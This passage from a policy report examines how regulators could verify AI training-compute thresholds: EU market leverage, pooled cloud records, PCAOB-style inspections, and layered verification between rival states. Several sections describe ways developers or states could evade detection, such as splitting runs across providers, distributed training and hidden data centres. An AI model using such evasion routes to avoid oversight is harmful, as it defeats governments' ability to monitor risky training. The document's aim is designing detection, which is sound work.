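The EU may also hesitate to use its power against companies that do need its market. An unnamed EU official admitted in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. If thousands of European businesses have built products on a model, withdrawing it would hurt them as well as the developer. The threat of withdrawal is therefore least credible for the most widely used models, and a dispute over whether a training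 run used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would hardly justify carrying it out.

Control over market access also helps the Commission get answers more than it helps ensure they are true. The Commission can see when a developer refuses to reply and can punish it for refusing. If a developer sends a false figure from abroad, the Commission has to detect the error before it can punish the developer, and most of the records that could reveal it are in places where its officials have no power to inspect them. The EU can probably get a compute declaration from any company that wants to sell there, but checking one will often require help from the government of the country where the developer or its chips are located.

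## Cooperation between regulators and between rival states

Even a regulator that could get a truthful account of every chip on its own territory might miss a training run that crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer rents H100s from four cloud providers, in Ireland, Norway, Malaysia and the United States, and does 3 × 10^24 FLOP of a single model's training with each. At 40% utilisation, each provider would bill about 2.1 million chip-hours, which is too few to trigger even a cautious provider's first warning at 2.8 million. The total is over the EU threshold:

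4 × 3 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer must notify the European Commission, just as it would if it had trained the model in one building. But no provider or national authority has a record of more than 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, so somebody has to collect all four records and add up the totals.

### How developers can split a run

A developer might try to avoid reporting requirements by splitting a training run across several compute providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to "structuring" in finance, where criminals break a large transfer into small ones that banks don't have to report. In the simplest version, which needs no new technology, the developer trains with one provider for a while, then copies the partly trained weights to the next provider and continues training there.

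A developer can also train a model at several sites at once. Each site trains its own copy on different data, and the sites regularly combine their results. This used to require extremely fast connections. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer methods reduce the communication needed, often by a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Startups have used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, combined its results only once every 38 minutes.

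So far these models have been small and have performed worse than others of their size. Training INTELLECT-1 on about a trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

Splitting a training run across several data centres is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, and Google did it with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues expect it to become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

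In 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that splitting a training run across compute providers to evade a threshold would be impractical. If the threshold is just above the compute of existing models, and each new generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to split the run across more than ten large providers. This reasoning was sound for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but it is much weaker for 10^25 FLOP today, because the largest known runs are far above that and a few medium-sized providers would be enough.

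### What the records need in common

The four bills would look the same if the developer had trained four separate models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and none of those would be above the threshold. A pooled total could also be too high because of double counting. If one provider resells another's chips, both might report the same chip-hours. Regulators would therefore have to agree on some standards before pooling their records:

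| What to standardise | What could go wrong without it | Possible standard |
|---|---|---|
| Units | One provider reports chip-hours, another reports FLOP at an assumed utilisation | Type and number of chips, hours, number format |
| Counting rules | The same work can come to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP in the EU and 9.0 × 10^25 in California | Hours for each kind of work, to which each regulator applies its own law |
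| Identity of the developer | Shell companies rent chips under different names | One identifier for each ultimate owner |
| Identity of the run | Regulators add up separate models, or miss parts of the same one | A run number that the developer gives every provider, with hashes of the first and last checkpoints |

The hashes would help when a developer moves a run between providers. If the last checkpoint at one provider has the same hash as the first checkpoint at another, both providers worked on the same model. A developer could defeat this check by changing a single parameter, but it would then struggle to claim that it had left out part of the run by mistake.

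Heim and colleagues want providers to record a customer's computing speed as well as its total compute. A customer that rents 16,000 H100s for a week uses 2.7 million chip-hours, just under the first warning level. But at that speed it would need only 18 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is a good reason to ask whether it was training elsewhere the week before.

Pooling also requires providers to report much smaller customers than they otherwise would. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they would be satisfied if avoiding detection stretched training to three years or more, since the model would then be out of date. At 40% utilisation, about 270 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in three years. To meet that standard, a central body would have to know about every customer with more than 270 H100s across all providers. If a customer could spread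 them over ten providers, each provider would have to report rentals of as few as 27 chips. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figures would be 2,700 and 270.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting split runs is probably feasible. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of the most advanced models. These providers already collect most of the necessary data, and could report it to a central body, identifying customers by number instead of name. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on the body and its procedures.

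The assumption about the number of providers fits the American thresholds better than the European one. About 530 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 months, and far more than ten companies can supply that many. Rahman and Tajdari add that the method works only if every provider can recognise training. If a customer disguises part of a run as something else, the pooled total will omit that part. Regulators could instead add up all of a customer's chip-hours, whatever they were used for, but then every company that serves many users would appear to exceed the threshold.

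*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if developers learned to train dangerous models on many small clusters that nobody monitors. Internet providers could look for the data traffic this training produces, although a competent developer might disguise it. Governments could also limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lower the size at which monitoring begins, which would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

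### Cooperation among friendly regulators

Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have an agreement that adequately protects the information. To share compute records in return, the foreign regulator also needs the power to collect them. The United States has no federal compute threshold and the British scheme is voluntary, so for now neither government has many compute records to exchange.

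Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could report on a foreign customer to the government of the customer's home country, if that country is an ally. The two governments would then exchange the information they needed. An American cloud company with a German customer would report to a European authority, so the US government would not have to collect data on Europeans directly. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. Bills for chip-hours contain little personal data, so sharing them should raise fewer legal problems.

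Regulators could save more work by accepting each other's checks. American and European medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, after spending several years assessing each other's inspectorates. For training compute, it would be safer to accept another regulator's facts than its conclusions. A model found to be below California's threshold could still be above an EU threshold of the same size, because the two laws count compute differently. A confirmed number of chip-hours would be useful under both laws.

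A regulator may be too lenient with its own country's companies. Heim and colleagues also expect some governments to attract developers with light rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. They propose a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. A country's access to the US banking system depends partly on its compliance with those standards, and its access to advanced chips could similarly depend on its oversight of compute. This would work only as long as the United States and its allies make the best chips, and it could reduce American chip companies' sales.

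Authorities can also inspect on each other's behalf. Under EU competition law, a national authority can search a company's premises at the request of an authority in another member state. But this only works if the inspecting authority has the necessary powers. Few countries have given any official the right to enter a data centre to enforce a compute threshold, and the AI Office cannot do so in a case about a model.

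The closest thing AI has to an existing arrangement is the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others set up in 2024. Its members have tested models together, but they focus on what models can do, and most have no power to demand training records. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give such a network authority to oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold and pause development if the risks were unacceptable. California's SB 53 allows limited recognition of another regulator's rules. The state can let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if there is one.

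### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

The agreement that let American inspectors examine Chinese audit firms shows that governments can cooperate even when they distrust each other. Since 2002, US law has required firms that audit companies listed in the United States to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). China refused for years, citing national security and state secrets. It agreed because a 2020 US law would otherwise have banned trading in a company's shares after three years in a row without inspections.

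In August 2022, the two sides signed an agreement that gave the PCAOB the right to choose which firms and audits to inspect, to see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and to interview staff. Beijing had already proposed dropping a rule that Chinese regulators must take the lead in such inspections. More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the PCAOB declared that it had full access. The threat of a trading ban remained, and that same month Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two.

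In May 2023, the PCAOB reported that its inspections had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined at KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong. The auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions, but this did not mean that the companies' accounts were false. Six months later, the PCAOB announced fines totalling $7.9 million against three Chinese audit firms and four individuals. Some of the fines were for staff cheating in training exams. The PCAOB also extended its inspections in 2023 to firms that together audited nearly all the US-listed companies with Chinese auditors.

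An agreement on compute could copy several features of this deal. Inspectors would choose for themselves which training runs to check, read unredacted job logs and question the engineers. They could do much of this in a third location, as the PCAOB did in Hong Kong, because logs and invoices are easy to move.

The incentive would be harder to copy. The Chinese companies wanted American investors and stood to lose their listings. Access to chips might be a similar incentive. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how exported chips were used, it could replace some of its bans on whole countries with narrower rules. A Chinese developer might accept inspections in return for better chips, but would have little reason to if China could make equally good ones.

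Auditors also write their working papers so that others can check them, whereas developers keep job logs for their own engineers, in whatever format is convenient. Even with full access, inspectors would struggle to compare two companies' logs until regulators agreed on a standard format.

### A plan for rival states

The PCAOB's inspectors were looking for bad audits, and Beijing had little reason to help the firms hide them. Under an agreement to limit AI, the government itself might cheat, and its companies, regulators and police could all help conceal a training run.

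Baker and colleagues set out to design checks that would work even then. In their plan, developers and data-centre owners first declare what chips they have and what they used them for, through technology that keeps the details secret. The other side then has to verify four things, which for a compute threshold would be:

1. The developer trained the declared models as it says, with the declared amount of compute.
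2. Those models comply with the agreement, for example because they are below the threshold or have passed the required tests.
3. The declared data centres did no other large training runs.
4. No hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist that could do such a run.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors caught 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would build a hidden data centre.

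A state could also split undeclared training between two places. It might do 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a known data centre and another 6 × 10^24 in a secret one, for a total above 10^25. Baker and colleagues suggest that each check should be able to detect half the amount that the agreement forbids. If each check could detect anything above 5 × 10^24, the total could not exceed 10^25 undetected.

They then describe six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that could in principle verify all four points:

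| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Chips sign certificates of what they ran, and could refuse forbidden work | Hardware flaws; a rival may have designed or made the chips |
| 2. Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved how to analyse the data |
| 3. Sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate secure computers |
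| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| 5. Staff interviews | Interviewers look for contradictions | Staff may lie successfully |
| 6. Intelligence agencies | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | More hostile, and hard for others to confirm |

Taps and sensors can't find a hidden data centre because nobody would have installed them there. To deal with hidden sites, those two layers would rely on tracking chips from the factory onward, or on sealed servers that block forbidden work wherever they are.

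Several layers are harder to evade than one because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one detecting it would be 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. With six layers it would be about 98%. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but that is doubtful for the ones that depend on people, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

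*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests ways to strengthen the human layers of verification. Other states could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. An AI agreement could also bar each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, as arms control treaties from SALT I to New START did.

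Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors who find something suspicious escalate gradually. They could ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, apply more intrusive checks there, and demand that a cluster pause its work or impose partial penalties. Because it might be unclear whether a company had acted alone, an agreement could require each government to report violations on its own territory. A government should normally learn of violations before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report them would count against it.

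#### How soon, and how sure?

Baker and colleagues believe that states could "eventually" verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, and they found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified. But they warn that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers need relatively little preparation and could provide some assurance sooner. Verification would still not be certain, and they give 90% confidence as an example of what a government might accept.

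Other experts disagree widely about the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that, by the most optimistic estimate, hardware good enough for use between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic expert view was that it is impossible. The board recommends starting with simpler methods, such as self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. Under one model it describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and a cloud provider would confirm the notification before letting the developer use the chips.

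### Thresholds in proposed agreements

The difficulty of verification depends heavily on where an agreement sets its threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposals from 2025 that name figures. Their authors are Aaron Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Some also limit the speed of a computing cluster, which the table converts into H100s at their peak speed:

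| Proposal | Monitoring or licence from | Ban on training above | Clusters monitored or licensed from | Ban on clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

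The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 100,000. At 40% utilisation, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours, while 10^27 takes about 700 million. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a ban above 10^27 might not yet affect anyone. A ban above 10^24 would cover many models that people already use.

Speed limits help because officials can check a cluster before anyone has trained anything on it. How much they help depends on how long a cluster just under the speed limit would take to reach the limit on total compute. A cluster just too small to need a licence would take more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, but less than four months under Aguirre's. Under Aguirre's proposal, inspectors would therefore also have to watch for unlicensed training on smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s, the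 limit in Scher and colleagues' proposal, would need 18 days at 40% utilisation to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

Lower thresholds mean more models to check, about ten times as many at 10^23 FLOP as at 10^25 by Epoch AI's 2025 counts. The number of sites to check also grows quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for 100 H100s, compared with at most about 1,300 above 10 megawatts. Most of the data centres in the larger group contain ordinary servers, but someone would have to confirm that.

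Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, so the plan fits a threshold of 10^25 or higher. A developer could break a ban at 10^24 with about 325 H100s in the same period, far fewer chips than the plan was meant for.

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so some proposals include regular reviews of the threshold. In one described by Scholefield and colleagues, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider it. Baker and colleagues think that verification probably cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and that its purpose should be to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

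### Sovereignty, espionage and political will

The technical studies mostly describe what would be possible if governments agreed. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. These problems could prevent an agreement even if satellites and chip security were good enough to verify it. Several countries, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, have also been considering adding to their own computing capacity. Heim and colleagues think this could make them less interested in common rules.

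The United States and China both have reason to fear espionage, and neither would readily believe that the other's inspectors were only measuring training compute. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to help its intelligence services when asked. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

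Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is a fair precedent for disclosing locations, but not for exposing model weights, which a spy can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centres and run the most sensitive checks there.

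Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, raises a more basic objection. In Ansari's summary, he argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over all such computing, which is unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Kryś and colleagues reply that distributed training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce how many a developer needs. The most advanced models will probably still be trained by companies with huge data centres, which are easy to find. Mueller's objection is therefore more persuasive against a threshold of 10^22 FLOP than against one of 10^26.

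Political will is the hardest of these to secure. In 2024, Heim and colleagues saw some grounds for hope because the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and had agreed with each other to work on reducing AI risks. But Scholefield and colleagues point out that many international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

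Even if governments had the political will, suitable hardware would not be ready for at least two years, on the most optimistic estimate. An agreement reached sooner would have to start with declarations, shared cloud records, inspections and human sources, and add the technical checks later.
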